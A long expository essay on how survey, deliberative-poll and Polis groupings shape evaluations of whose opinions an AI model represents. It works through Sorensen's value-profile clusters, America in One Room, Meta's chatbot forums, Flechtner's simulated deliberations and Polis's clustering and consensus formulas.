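This test also depends on how respondents are grouped, because the correlations come from the averages of ten groups. Grouping the same respondents differently could change the correlations, as in Openshaw's experiments with Iowa's counties. Williams and colleagues suggest having a model answer the whole survey as one simulated person, so that researchers could calculate the correlations across individuals.

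### How well labels predict opinions

If people with the same label often disagree, knowing the label doesn't tell you much about what any one of them thinks. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much it tells you. They trained a language model to predict how a person would rate or answer something new, and recorded how much different kinds of information about the person improved the predictions.

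They report the improvement in nats. A gain of x nats means that the model gave people's actual answers eˣ times as much probability, on geometric average. A gain of 0.01 nats raises that probability by about 1%, and 0.1 nats raises it by about 11%.

The researchers compared demographic labels with computed clusters. To make the clusters, another language model read some of each person's past ratings and wrote a "value profile", a list of beliefs that might explain those ratings. An algorithm then searched 100 of these profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings, and assigned each person to the profile that fitted them best. The table shows the gains in nats on four of the six datasets.

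| Dataset | Best single label | All labels | 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES (toxicity of chatbot conversations) | 0.002 (country) | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar (hate speech) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.003 | −0.004 | 0.029 | 0.036 |
| OpinionQA (US opinions) | 0.091 (ideology) | 0.128 | 0.088 | 0.109 | 0.121 |
| Habermas (UK opinions) | 0.009 (party) | 0.016 | −0.002 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

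On DICES, demographic labels had almost no predictive value, while grouping people into two clusters helped a great deal. The two clusters mainly separated people who tolerate offensive language from people who don't. When these were divided further into four, members of every demographic group fell into different clusters. In the dissertation that includes this work, Sorensen describes the clusters as "far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size".

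That description fits DICES much better than OpinionQA, where two clusters did about as well as political ideology and largely reproduced it. One cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives. All eleven labels together did better than eight clusters, but the comparison is uneven because eleven labels can be combined in thousands of ways. Combining the labels with each person's own value profile gave the best predictions, with a gain of 0.158.

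The clusters made predictions slightly worse on the Habermas dataset, which has only about 3,100 ratings. Sorensen and colleagues warn that results from such small datasets are noisy. The paper's appendix also lists the same clusters for Habermas as for DICES, including "High tolerance for offensive language", which has little to do with British policy debates. That may be a copying error, but if the researchers did use those clusters, the poor result isn't surprising.

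The comparison gives clusters one advantage, because the algorithm assigns people to them using their earlier answers to the same kind of question, while a label like "aged 65 or over" contains no such information. It may be fairer to judge a label by how many earlier answers would be equally informative. On OpinionQA, knowing someone's ideology was more informative than four earlier answers but less informative than eight. On DICES, a single earlier rating gave a gain of 0.025, more than all the labels together.

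Labels also differ greatly in how much they help predict a person's answers. On OpinionQA, race improved predictions by 0.004, and sex, education and income by 0.002 each, compared with 0.069 for party and 0.091 for ideology. The most useful labels are the ones people choose to describe their own beliefs. Even with all eleven labels, the model predicted only 61% of answers correctly, up from 52% with no information about the person.

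A label that predicts little can also make an audit more reassuring than it should be. With the OpinionQA score, the gap between a model's results for two groups can't exceed the distance between the groups. If men's and women's answers differ by 0.03 on the same scale, a model's scores for men and women can differ by at most 0.03, even if the model is far from both. An evaluator who found no gender gap would therefore learn very little about which viewpoints the model leaves out.

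Groups can have real average differences that are too small to help predict what individuals will say. This may be why gender didn't help predict ratings on DICES, while Ali and colleagues found a significant gap between men and women. The results may also differ because Ali and colleagues used only gender-related prompts.

### Why use preset groups anyway

Preset groups are transparent because anyone can understand who belongs to "people aged 65 or over" and check the group's size against a census. Membership in a value-profile cluster is harder to understand because it depends on which ratings a language model read, what it wrote about them and which 100 profiles the researchers sampled.

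Transparent definitions are also easier to understand, so readers can spot questionable ones. Williams and colleagues counted people as liberal if they placed themselves at 1 to 3 on a ten-point political scale and as conservative at 8 to 10, which left everyone from 4 to 7 out of both groups. They took their definition of "old people", those born in or before 1980, from a Reddit forum.

Preset groups are also easier to compare over time. An evaluator can test next year's model against the same age bands and countries, whereas clusters computed from new ratings may divide people differently. However, only the preset groups' definitions stay fixed. Wu and Bodhwani note that a label's meaning can shift between surveys and social settings, and "conservative" may not describe the same opinions in ten years.

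Discrimination law is another reason to group people by demographics. Laws in the United States and the European Union name characteristics such as race, sex, religion and age. Anyone checking whether a product treats people worse because of one of these has to group people by it, even if it predicts their opinions poorly. If a chatbot served older people badly, clusters that cut across age could hide the problem. This explains why Sorensen and colleagues still see a need for demographic data when checking for disparities between groups, even though their clusters often predicted ratings better than demographics did. It doesn't follow that the law requires a chatbot to match each group's opinions.

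These reasons support using labels to check how a model treats people, which is different from treating each label as a viewpoint. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar distinction. They consider demographic attributes most defensible when used to define and audit a population, and warn against assuming that a group has one standard opinion.

Sorensen and colleagues also give an ethical argument against labels, which is that people don't choose the country they are born in but can to some extent choose their values. They suggest that it may be fairer to represent people by values they endorse, and that people could write or correct their own profiles. The profiles in the experiments don't yet do this, because they were a language model's guesses.

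Finally, preset groups are harder to adjust after the results are in. An evaluator who has committed to Pew's age bands can't create a new group from the people who disliked an answer. But with 60 groups, the evaluator still has a lot of freedom to choose which results to report. If a model treated all 60 equally well and the evaluator tested each for a difference at the usual 5% level, about three would appear to differ by chance. The evaluator therefore needs to report the results for every group or name the important groups before running the test.

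## Deliberative polls: groups fixed before people discuss

An ordinary survey records what people think when a pollster contacts them, which may be the first time they have considered the question. In a deliberative poll, the same people answer the same questions twice, before and after they learn about the subject and discuss it. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers choose the groups and answer options in advance, as in the surveys behind OpinionQA, but the second round of answers shows whether those groups still fit people after they have talked to each other.

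### How the method works

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population, stratified so that certain kinds of people appear in roughly the right proportions.
2. Participants answer a first survey before they see any material. They rate each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
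3. They receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views checks it for balance and accuracy.
4. The organisers randomly assign people to small groups, where a moderator leads them through the arguments without taking a side.
5. Each small group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold competing views, and the panel answers them in front of everyone.
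6. Participants privately complete the same survey again. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without taking part in anything in between.

There is no public vote and no attempt to reach a consensus, which should reduce the pressure to go along with the group.

The organisers set boundaries at several of these steps. Their choice of strata determines which kinds of people the sample is sure to include. The proposals fix the positions that participants can support or oppose, and the briefing determines which reasons everyone hears. After the second survey, the organisers choose which subgroups' changes to report.

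### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 people served as the control group.

Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. A proposal qualified if at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans were at the other. In each party, a majority of those who took a position also had to be on the same side as the party's most extreme members. The table shows average ratings for five of these proposals.

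| Proposal | Democrats, before → after | Republicans, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
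| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Some of these changes were very large. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties' averages ended up closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, while the control group barely changed. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that didn't meet the criteria for polarisation.

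On all 26 proposals, people who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side. Some of this was inevitable, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But the two extremes converged significantly more than in the control group, so the discussion seems to have had an effect.

The main comparison by party covers only participants who identified as Democrats or Republicans. An additional analysis adds independents who lean towards one of the parties. Independents who lean towards neither party took part in the discussions but aren't included in either analysis.

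### Meta's forums on AI

Since 2022, Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to ask the public about its products through deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums. In the October 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave towards their users, and 1,108 others formed the control group. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 38 proposals.

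One of several proposals about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on was to use those of organisations in the user's own country, unless their views conflicted with human rights or marginalised some groups. Support rose from 57.5% to 70.4% in Germany and from 51.4% to 62.4% in the United States. It also rose in Brazil and Spain, but not significantly. Without the exception for human rights, the proposal had 30.0% support in Germany and 38.7% in the United States after the discussions.

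The share of participants who wanted every answer to remind them that they were talking to a machine fell from 33.6% to 19% in the United States and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain. Support for using people's past conversations without telling them fell in all four countries.

Chang and colleagues also compared men and women, age groups, levels of education, and people who had or hadn't used chatbots. Discussion narrowed the gaps between some of these groups and widened others. In Spain, the gap between men and women on whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots narrowed from about 19 percentage points to 12. In Brazil, the gap on whether chatbots should be humanlike widened from 7.2 points to 13.9.

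Some subgroups were far too small to support any conclusion. The report describes Spaniards with only a primary education as 30 to 40 points less favourable than others towards predictable chatbots. They made up 0.98% of the 414 Spanish participants, or about four people.

The full sample may also be unrepresentative, because 9.5% of the 16,344 people first surveyed by the polling company YouGov took part. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and Chang and colleagues consider them generalisable to each country. But weighting can't correct for differences within those categories, for instance if people curious about AI were more likely to give up a weekend.

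Later forums covered AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In October 2024, Meta brought together 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey to discuss how proactive and personalised agents should be. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) treats the five countries as separate deliberations, with 1,033 people in the control groups. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants were positive about agents but less comfortable with them completing tasks in ways the user couldn't see.

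In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash for a forum with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants supported agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to medical and financial uses if the user had to approve the final step. Participants also preferred that agents ask about a user's culture rather than infer it from location or language. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* announced another forum for 2026, with more companies.

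### When discussion changes the groups

If people change their minds during a discussion, groups based on their earlier opinions may no longer describe them. In the example of the 100 residents and the car-free streets, twenty residents (C2) opposed the plan because the city had never consulted anyone. Suppose the city now holds a deliberative poll, which removes that objection. Fifteen of the twenty come to support car-free streets with exemptions, and the other five now oppose the plan because of local shops. Everyone else keeps the same view. Answer A, which argues for exemptions, now gets a 5 from the fifteen and still gets a 2 from the five.

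| Groups used | Ratings used | Coverage of A | Weighted coverage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | Before | 2/4 | 0.6 |
| Before discussion | After | 3/4 | 0.8 |
| After discussion | After | 2/3 | 0.75 |

Answer A is the same in every row. The second row is misleading because C2's mean rating is now (15 × 5 + 5 × 2) ÷ 20 = 4.25, which is above the cut-off of 4. Five people who still oppose the plan therefore count as represented by an answer in favour of it.

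Demographic groups don't have this problem in the same form, because a weekend of discussion doesn't change anyone's age, though it can change which age groups think alike. Before the 2023 forum, Brazilians aged 55 and over were 13 to 20 points less willing than younger participants to let chatbots built as entertaining characters or assistants be offensive. Afterwards, those aged 45 to 54 sided with the older group, so the main division was at 45. Only about 42 Brazilians were in that age band, so the shift may be partly chance. Still, an evaluator who had merged everyone under 55 based on the first survey would have missed the shift.

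Other labels can change during the event. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, so anyone comparing users with non-users has to say which survey the label comes from.

People may also have no opinion at first. Before the discussions, 19.2% of German participants answered "don't know" when asked whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour unpredictable and edgy answers. Afterwards, 5.3% did. Dividing the participants into supporters and opponents based on the first survey would have left out almost a fifth of them, most of whom later gave an opinion.

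### Which opinions should an AI answer match?

The argument for using the first survey is that it describes the people who use chatbots, few of whom have spent a weekend questioning experts. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) distinguishes a "mirror" criterion, which requires that people can recognise themselves in a picture of the public, from a "reflective" one, which requires that they have weighed their views against conflicting values. Someone who opposes car-free streets and never sees that opposition in a chatbot's answer is poorly served, even if a discussion might have changed their mind.

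Revel and Pénigaud also point out that the second survey estimates what people would think under better conditions, which the organisers design. The changes may not last either. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants and control group of America in One Room again about a year later. They found significant differences in voting intention between the groups, but in an earlier paper Fishkin and Siu note that some other effects had faded.

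However, people's first answers can be poor evidence of what they want. Fishkin and colleagues argue that many partisans form their opinions without seriously considering the other side's arguments. People may also lack relevant knowledge, particularly about new technology. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 39.5% to 60.0% during the 2023 forum. A company deciding how its chatbot should behave has good reason to prefer the opinions of people who understand the product.

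A chatbot that presents arguments may also change its users' opinions, much as a briefing does. *DeliberationBench* (2026) therefore uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging a chatbot's influence, on the grounds that people often consider the persuasion in such polls beneficial rather than manipulative. For this purpose, the change in opinion between surveys matters more than the results of either survey alone.

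A model that matches people's answers in the first survey may not match them in the second. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gives people and simulated respondents the same balanced briefing and compares how their answers change. A model can match the human change, exaggerate it, show almost no change, or change in the opposite direction. On questions about outgroups, people became more moderate, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less moderate.

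Whether to use opinions from before or after the discussions depends on the claim. A developer who says that a chatbot reflects its users should compare it with what those users think now, while one who uses public opinion to justify a rule has a stronger case with considered opinions. For Overton pluralism, a view doesn't become unreasonable because some of its supporters abandoned it, so an evaluator could include the views from both surveys. The two surveys can give different lists if a view needs a minimum level of support to count. With a minimum of 10%, support for the savings bond would count as a view among Republicans before the discussions, when 15% held it, but not afterwards, when 5% did.

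### Five viewpoints for every topic

Researchers have also used opinions recorded before a discussion to create participants for simulated discussions. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) examined whether groups of language models deliberate as people do. The study included 1,980 runs, each with five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. It used models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The agents held a discussion in two-thirds of the runs, and the other runs served as a baseline.

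Agents and people completed the same surveys, in which they rated a list of considerations and ranked possible policies. The average distance between two people's answers fell from 18.8 to 17.6 during an assembly. The average distance between two agents' answers started at only about 6.5 and rose slightly. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the agents rarely defended incompatible positions.

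Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies. For each pair of participants, let r_C be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and r_P the correlation between their policy rankings. The index is

1 − 2 × the average of |r_C − r_P| over all pairs

If two residents have r_C = 0.8 and r_P = 0.2, their index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. If discussion brings their rankings closer and r_P rises to 0.6, the index rises to 0.6. When the index is high, grouping people by their reasons should give much the same result as grouping them by their preferred policies, so an evaluator's choice between the two matters less. The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies, but only by about 0.029 among agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate.

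The agents may have been so alike because they all had the same instructions. To test this, Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics, using profiles based on real assembly members. K-means clustering divided the members into five groups by how they had rated the considerations before deliberating. A language model then wrote a profile of each group from the five considerations on which that group differed most from the average, and each of the five agents received one profile.

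The profiles raised the initial distance between agents to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index didn't improve. The agents' agreement grew on the considerations but not on the policies, whereas people's agreement had grown more on the policies. Flechtner concludes that adding diversity in this way doesn't reproduce human deliberation.

Setting k at five assumes that every topic has five viewpoints and that each deserves one agent. On Australia's energy future, the five clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people. The three smallest had five of the 29 members (17%) but received three of the five agents. On Swiss health care, one person out of 56 formed a cluster alone and also got an agent. Flechtner attributes the uneven sizes to the structure of people's views. That may be true, but k-means returns five clusters whenever k is five, and a cluster of one could be a rare viewpoint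 or just someone with unusual answers. Silhouette scores for other values of k would help to show whether five was reasonable.

Equal seats are defensible for bringing many different views into a discussion, but such a group doesn't represent the assembly. The profiles also exaggerated people's opinions. One Swiss cluster rated a consideration 0.64 standard deviations above average, and the instructions for writing its profile turned this into "rates very high". This may be why the agents differed more than the people did. The agents were also told to keep to their viewpoint in both surveys, which could explain some of their failure to converge on policies. Flechtner describes the pilot as diagnostic rather than confirmatory.

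### Do the organisers decide what people can think?

Revel and Pénigaud criticise deliberative polls for restricting people to options that someone else wrote, although most policy problems are open-ended. The 2023 forum shows how much the choice of options matters. After the discussions, 32.1% of German participants agreed that chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers, and 50.1% were opposed. When the proposal added "with the permission of the user", 58.4% agreed and 25.2% were opposed. If the organisers had left out the second version, the results would not have shown that most participants supported this kind of personalisation when users had to give permission.

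The sample can exclude viewpoints too. America in One Room included five polarised proposals on immigration, but no undocumented immigrants took part because the organisers recruited only registered voters. Fishkin and colleagues note that many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances and brought their experiences into the discussion. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, even though the forum was about chatbots in general.

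Defenders reply that every poll must frame its questions, and a deliberative poll does more than most to keep the framing fair. Experts with opposing views check the briefing, participants write their own questions for the panels, and moderators ask for arguments that the briefing missed. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Republicans also moved towards Democrats on immigration, while Democrats became less supportive of several expensive progressive proposals, which counts against a simple bias in the material.

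This is a good answer to the charge that the organisers push people towards one side. It is less convincing on missing options, because a briefing can balance "expand" and "don't expand" without mentioning exemptions. Participants may think of exemptions themselves, but the second survey has to repeat the first survey's questions to measure change. If a small group in Dallas had worked out a new compromise on refugees, the final figures couldn't have shown how many people supported it. Polis avoids this limit by letting participants add statements for others to vote on.

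## Polis: opinion groups computed from votes

Polis dates from 2012. Its users include political movements, the AI company Anthropic, and governments in Taiwan, Austria and Finland. In 2018 the German left-wing movement Aufstehen ("Stand Up") used it to ask early supporters what the movement should stand for. According to Gelauff, 33,547 people took part and cast more than two million votes.

The convener writes a prompt and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other. Small and colleagues, who include Polis's developers, recommend broad prompts like "What problems are you facing?" and advise against leading ones like "Should we ban all guns?".

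Polis groups people by their votes alone, so nobody has to decide in advance whether residents divide by age, car ownership or anything else. It never analyses the text of the statements, so it works the same way in any language but can't recognise duplicates. If participants submit ten versions of "parking is too expensive", two people who disagree about parking will differ on ten statements, and parking will affect the groups far more than an issue with only one statement. Small and colleagues note that duplicates become more common as a conversation grows.

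### From votes to a map

Polis puts the votes in a matrix, fills each gap with that statement's average vote, and uses principal component analysis to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. The analysis starts by subtracting each statement's average from every vote, which turns the filled gaps into zeros. Someone who voted on only a few statements therefore has a row of mostly zeros and lands near the centre, however strong their opinions are.

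To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by

√(C ÷ C_p)

where C is the number of statements in the conversation and C_p is the number this person voted on. With 128 statements, someone who voted on 32 moves twice as far from the centre, and someone who voted on 8 moves four times as far.

The correction treats a person's first few votes as a guide to all the votes they didn't cast. Small and colleagues added the square root because the correction was too strong without it. They warn that it can still be too strong early on, because Polis tends to show people the most revealing statements first. They also report a bug that counted statements moderators had removed as if everyone had voted on them, which weakened the correction in heavily moderated conversations. They describe the whole approach to missing votes as "somewhat ad hoc".

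Polis requires at least seven votes because people with fewer would clump together in the middle. Small and colleagues chose the number from experience and call it somewhat arbitrary. Gelauff found that people who have voted on every available statement also count, even if there were fewer than seven statements.

The minimum may exclude a sizeable share of participants from the opinion groups in a Polis report. Across 118 conversations, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session, and on average only 8.5% are known to have returned for a second. The largest conversations account for much of the first figure, and some people who cast few votes may have run out of statements to vote on.

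### From the map to opinion groups

Polis first uses k-means clustering to divide the map into 100 small clusters, mainly so that the display can update quickly. It then runs k-means again on those clusters to form two, three, four and five larger groups, and calculates the silhouette score for each number of groups. If the scores were 0.41 for two groups, 0.44 for three, 0.38 for four and 0.35 for five, three groups would be the best choice because that score is the highest.

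Polis changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best in four consecutive calculations. The best number can change back and forth as votes come in, and the delay keeps participants from seeing groups appear and disappear. If a conversation has two groups and the next calculations favour 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, Polis switches to three only after the last one. If voting had stopped one calculation earlier, the final report would have had two groups.

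To describe a group, Polis looks for statements that set its members apart from everyone else. It estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement as

P = (agreements in the group + 1) ÷ (votes in the group + 2)

and divides this by the same estimate for everyone outside the group. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate 1/2 when nobody has voted and keep it from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single vote.

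In the example of the 100 residents, suppose that 36 of the 40 opponents of more car-free streets agree that shops on closed streets should get compensation, compared with 15 of the 60 supporters. The estimates are 37/42 = 0.88 and 16/62 = 0.26, so opponents are about 3.4 times as likely to agree. Polis multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a large difference based on a handful of votes doesn't rank first. It does the same for disagreement, but uses statements that a group distinctively disagrees with only if it finds none that the group distinctively agrees with. Readers of the report then use the selected statements to work out what each group stands for.

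### Agreement across groups

Polis also looks for statements that all the groups support. It ranks them by group-informed consensus, which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. This is the product of the estimates P for all the groups:

group-informed consensus = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers P as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose Polis divides the residents into the 60 supporters (P) and the 40 opponents (C). Statement X says that disabled residents should be able to drive on any closed street, and 95% of supporters and 50% of opponents agree. Statement Y says that the city should close some streets for six months and then hold a vote, and 75% of each group agrees. Overall, 77 people agree with X and 75 agree with Y. But Polis ranks Y higher, because without the added 1 and 2, Y's score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and X's is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475.

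This ranking depends on the groups. The supporters consist of 30 people who want clean air (P1) and 30 who want exemptions for disabled people (P2). The opponents consist of 20 who want to protect local shops (C1) and 20 who object that the city never consulted anyone (C2). Suppose the agreements break down like this:

| Statement | P1 (30) | P2 (30) | C1 (20) | C2 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: let disabled residents drive on closed streets | 29 | 28 | 10 | 10 |
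| Y: try closures, then vote | 30 | 15 | 10 | 20 |

Half of P2 rejects the trial because it might start without exemptions, while everyone in C2 likes the idea of a vote. The same votes then give these scores:

| Groups | X | Y | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C | 0.475 | 0.563 | Y |
| P1, P2, C | 0.451 | 0.375 | X |
| P1, P2, C1, C2 | 0.226 | 0.250 | Y |

The added 1 and 2 lower all six scores slightly but don't change which statement ranks higher.

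Apart from that adjustment, splitting a group can't raise a statement's score. If a group with an agreement rate of p splits into groups with rates p₁ and p₂, p₁ × p₂ can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates, which can't be larger than p. The score falls furthest for statements on which the two new groups disagree, so the order of the statements can change. Scores also aren't comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups. A statement that 75% of every group supports scores 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five.

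The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* acknowledges that the measure can "vary significantly" with the chosen groups. It defends the product as a protection against the tyranny of the majority, because a small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring well. With groups of 90 and 10 people, a statement that all 90 support and all 10 reject scores 91/92 × 1/12 = 0.08, while a statement that half of each group supports scores 0.25. Ranking a statement with 50% support above one with 90% support makes sense if the ten people are a real minority with a shared concern. It's much harder to justify if they are a group only because the software had to divide the participants somewhere.

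*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises measures like this one for relying on a single partition. In one of its examples, a statement has 60 supporters, 30 from each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, the score is 30/70 × 30/30 = 0.43. If they have 50 members each, it is 30/50 × 30/50 = 0.36. The only difference is that 20 of the people who reject the statement have moved from the larger group to the smaller one.

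They also show that the product doesn't reward equal agreement rates. With groups of 70 and 30, a statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.36, while one supported by 43% of the larger group and 100% of the smaller scores 0.43. For a fixed number of supporters, the score is highest when equal numbers come from each group, as far as the group sizes allow. Remesh, another platform for large discussions, instead scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group, which would favour the one with 60% in both. Someone comparing results from the two platforms would therefore need to know how each one formed its groups and which measure it used.

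### How many groups Polis reports

Gelauff searched the web for published Polis data and analysed the 119 conversations that had at least 100 voters and a clear voting period. These conversations aren't a random sample, and 22 come from one Slovak organisation. The table compares the number of groups Polis reported with the number Gelauff recomputed from the final votes.

| Opinion groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
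|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Polis always divides participants into at least two groups. The count is exactly two in 74.6% of the reported results and 62.5% of the recomputed ones. Many of these publics may have had two camps, but from the count alone, readers can't tell them from publics without any clear division. Publishing the silhouette score would help, since it is lower when the groups aren't well separated.

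The recomputed number of groups differed from the reported one in 42 of the 112 conversations. It was higher in 33 and lower in 9. If the final votes are the right standard, Polis's reports had too few groups more often than too many. In the streets example, going from two groups to three changed which statement ranked higher.

The difference arises because Polis carries over the axes, group centres and number of groups from one calculation to the next, and k-means can produce different groups from different starting centres. Starting from the previous result makes the calculation faster and helps keep the map stable for viewers. Chance seems to matter much less. When Gelauff varied the random starting point of the first calculation, the grouping was identical in 97.8% of cases.

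Polis might therefore have reported a different number of groups if the same people had cast the same votes in a different order. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for a stable display during voting, but there seems to be no good reason for the order to affect a final report on what the public thinks.

It also makes the results difficult to check. Polis's exports include the final votes and groups, but not the earlier calculations or when they took place. Gelauff tried to reproduce the reported groups from these exports, couldn't do so "in any meaningful way", and found several bugs in the code. An outsider can count how many people agreed with a statement, but can't confirm that Polis's method produces the reported groups.

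Reports by facilitators, journalists and researchers often lead with the number of groups. Later studies can also reuse the groups. For instance, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses two groups identified by Polis to examine whether vague statements appeal to both sides. It scores each statement by the lower of the two groups' agreement rates, and reports that this score closely tracks the one Polis gets by multiplying the rates. It found that vagueness didn't help bridge the two sides. A second dataset supported this finding, which is useful because the first result depends on how well Polis's two groups represent the two sides.

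### What the convener decides

The convener can't move anyone from one opinion group to another, but does influence who votes, which statements they vote on and how many votes are missing from the matrix.

In Gelauff's data, the statements that conveners wrote before voting began (a median of 23) made up 17.6% of all statements in the median conversation. They probably affected the groups disproportionately. Small and colleagues point out that early statements collect more votes because more people have a chance to see them. Conveners' opening statements also drew more disagreement (29.4% of votes, compared with 17.0% for participants' statements), and principal component analysis gives more influence to statements on which votes vary more.

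In 61% of conversations, conveners also added statements after voting had started, with a median of nine additions. Some of these seem to be new versions of what participants had written. About 9.8% closely resembled a statement that a participant had submitted earlier, while only 0.2% resembled one submitted later. Polis has no way to edit a statement, so a convener who wants to fix a typo or change the wording has to reject the original and submit a replacement. Gelauff can't confirm that any particular pair is a replacement. If conveners do this, the wording that people vote on, and that later describes their group, may not be a participant's own.

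Moderators' rejections could distort the groups more seriously, because Polis ignores the votes on any statement they remove. Gelauff counted 180,944 such votes, 89% of them from people other than the statement's author. To see whether moderators were removing unpopular opinions, Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had as many votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because passes were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was only 2.6 points higher, which wasn't statistically significant.

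This suggests that conveners mostly removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant. However, the comparison includes only statements with at least ten votes from other participants, so it misses those that conveners rejected before anyone else saw them, which strict moderation allows. Small and colleagues accept that moderation can introduce bias, and write that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators" who try to avoid it.

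The moderation policy also affects how much of the matrix consists of real votes. Gelauff distinguishes 48 conversations in which people tended to vote on nearly everything from 64 in which statements kept accumulating. The first kind had a median of 85 statements and the second had 208. People in both spent about the same time voting, but the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the first kind and 15% in the second, where averages fill the other 85% of that participant's row. Accepting more statements lets more viewpoints into the conversation but leaves the software with less evidence about who holds them.

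Polis assumes that people agree with the statements they submit, so it records an agree vote for them without asking. Gelauff predicted submitters' opinions from their other votes and from how people had voted on similar statements. For 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data, Gelauff predicted that the submitter would disagree with their own statement. Some people may submit a view they oppose to see how others respond, but some of the predictions are surely wrong.

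Finally, the convener decides whom to recruit and when. Early participants don't see later statements unless they return, and few do. If a city invited cycling groups on Monday and shop owners on Friday, the two would vote on partly different statements. The groups on the map could then reflect when people arrived as well as what they think.

### Which statements participants see

When someone is ready for another statement, Polis picks one at random, but some statements are much more likely to come up than others. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists four considerations: how well a statement predicts where people fall on the map, how likely it is to foster consensus, how new it is, and how often people pass on it. Small and colleagues give the formula for a statement's priority, which is proportional to its chance of selection:

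priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here S is the number of votes so far, a is the estimated share of agreements and p is the estimated share of passes, both calculated with the same added 1 and 2 as before. E, the statement's extremity, is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if their only vote were to agree with it. The last factor starts at 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes arrive.

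The formula includes the share of agreements but not the share of disagreements, so it favours popular statements. Suppose two statements have the same extremity and ten votes each, and everyone agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. Then a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. The formula squares this 11-fold difference, so the first statement's priority is 121 times as high. With 30 votes each, it would be 31² = 961 times as high.

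Passes have an even larger effect. After only three votes, a statement with three agreements has 16 times the priority of one with three disagreements and 256 times the priority of one with three passes, again assuming equal extremity. Gelauff notes that a few early passes can keep participants from seeing a statement for a long time. A pass often means that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but the Computational Democracy Project mentions a debate about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of technical language.

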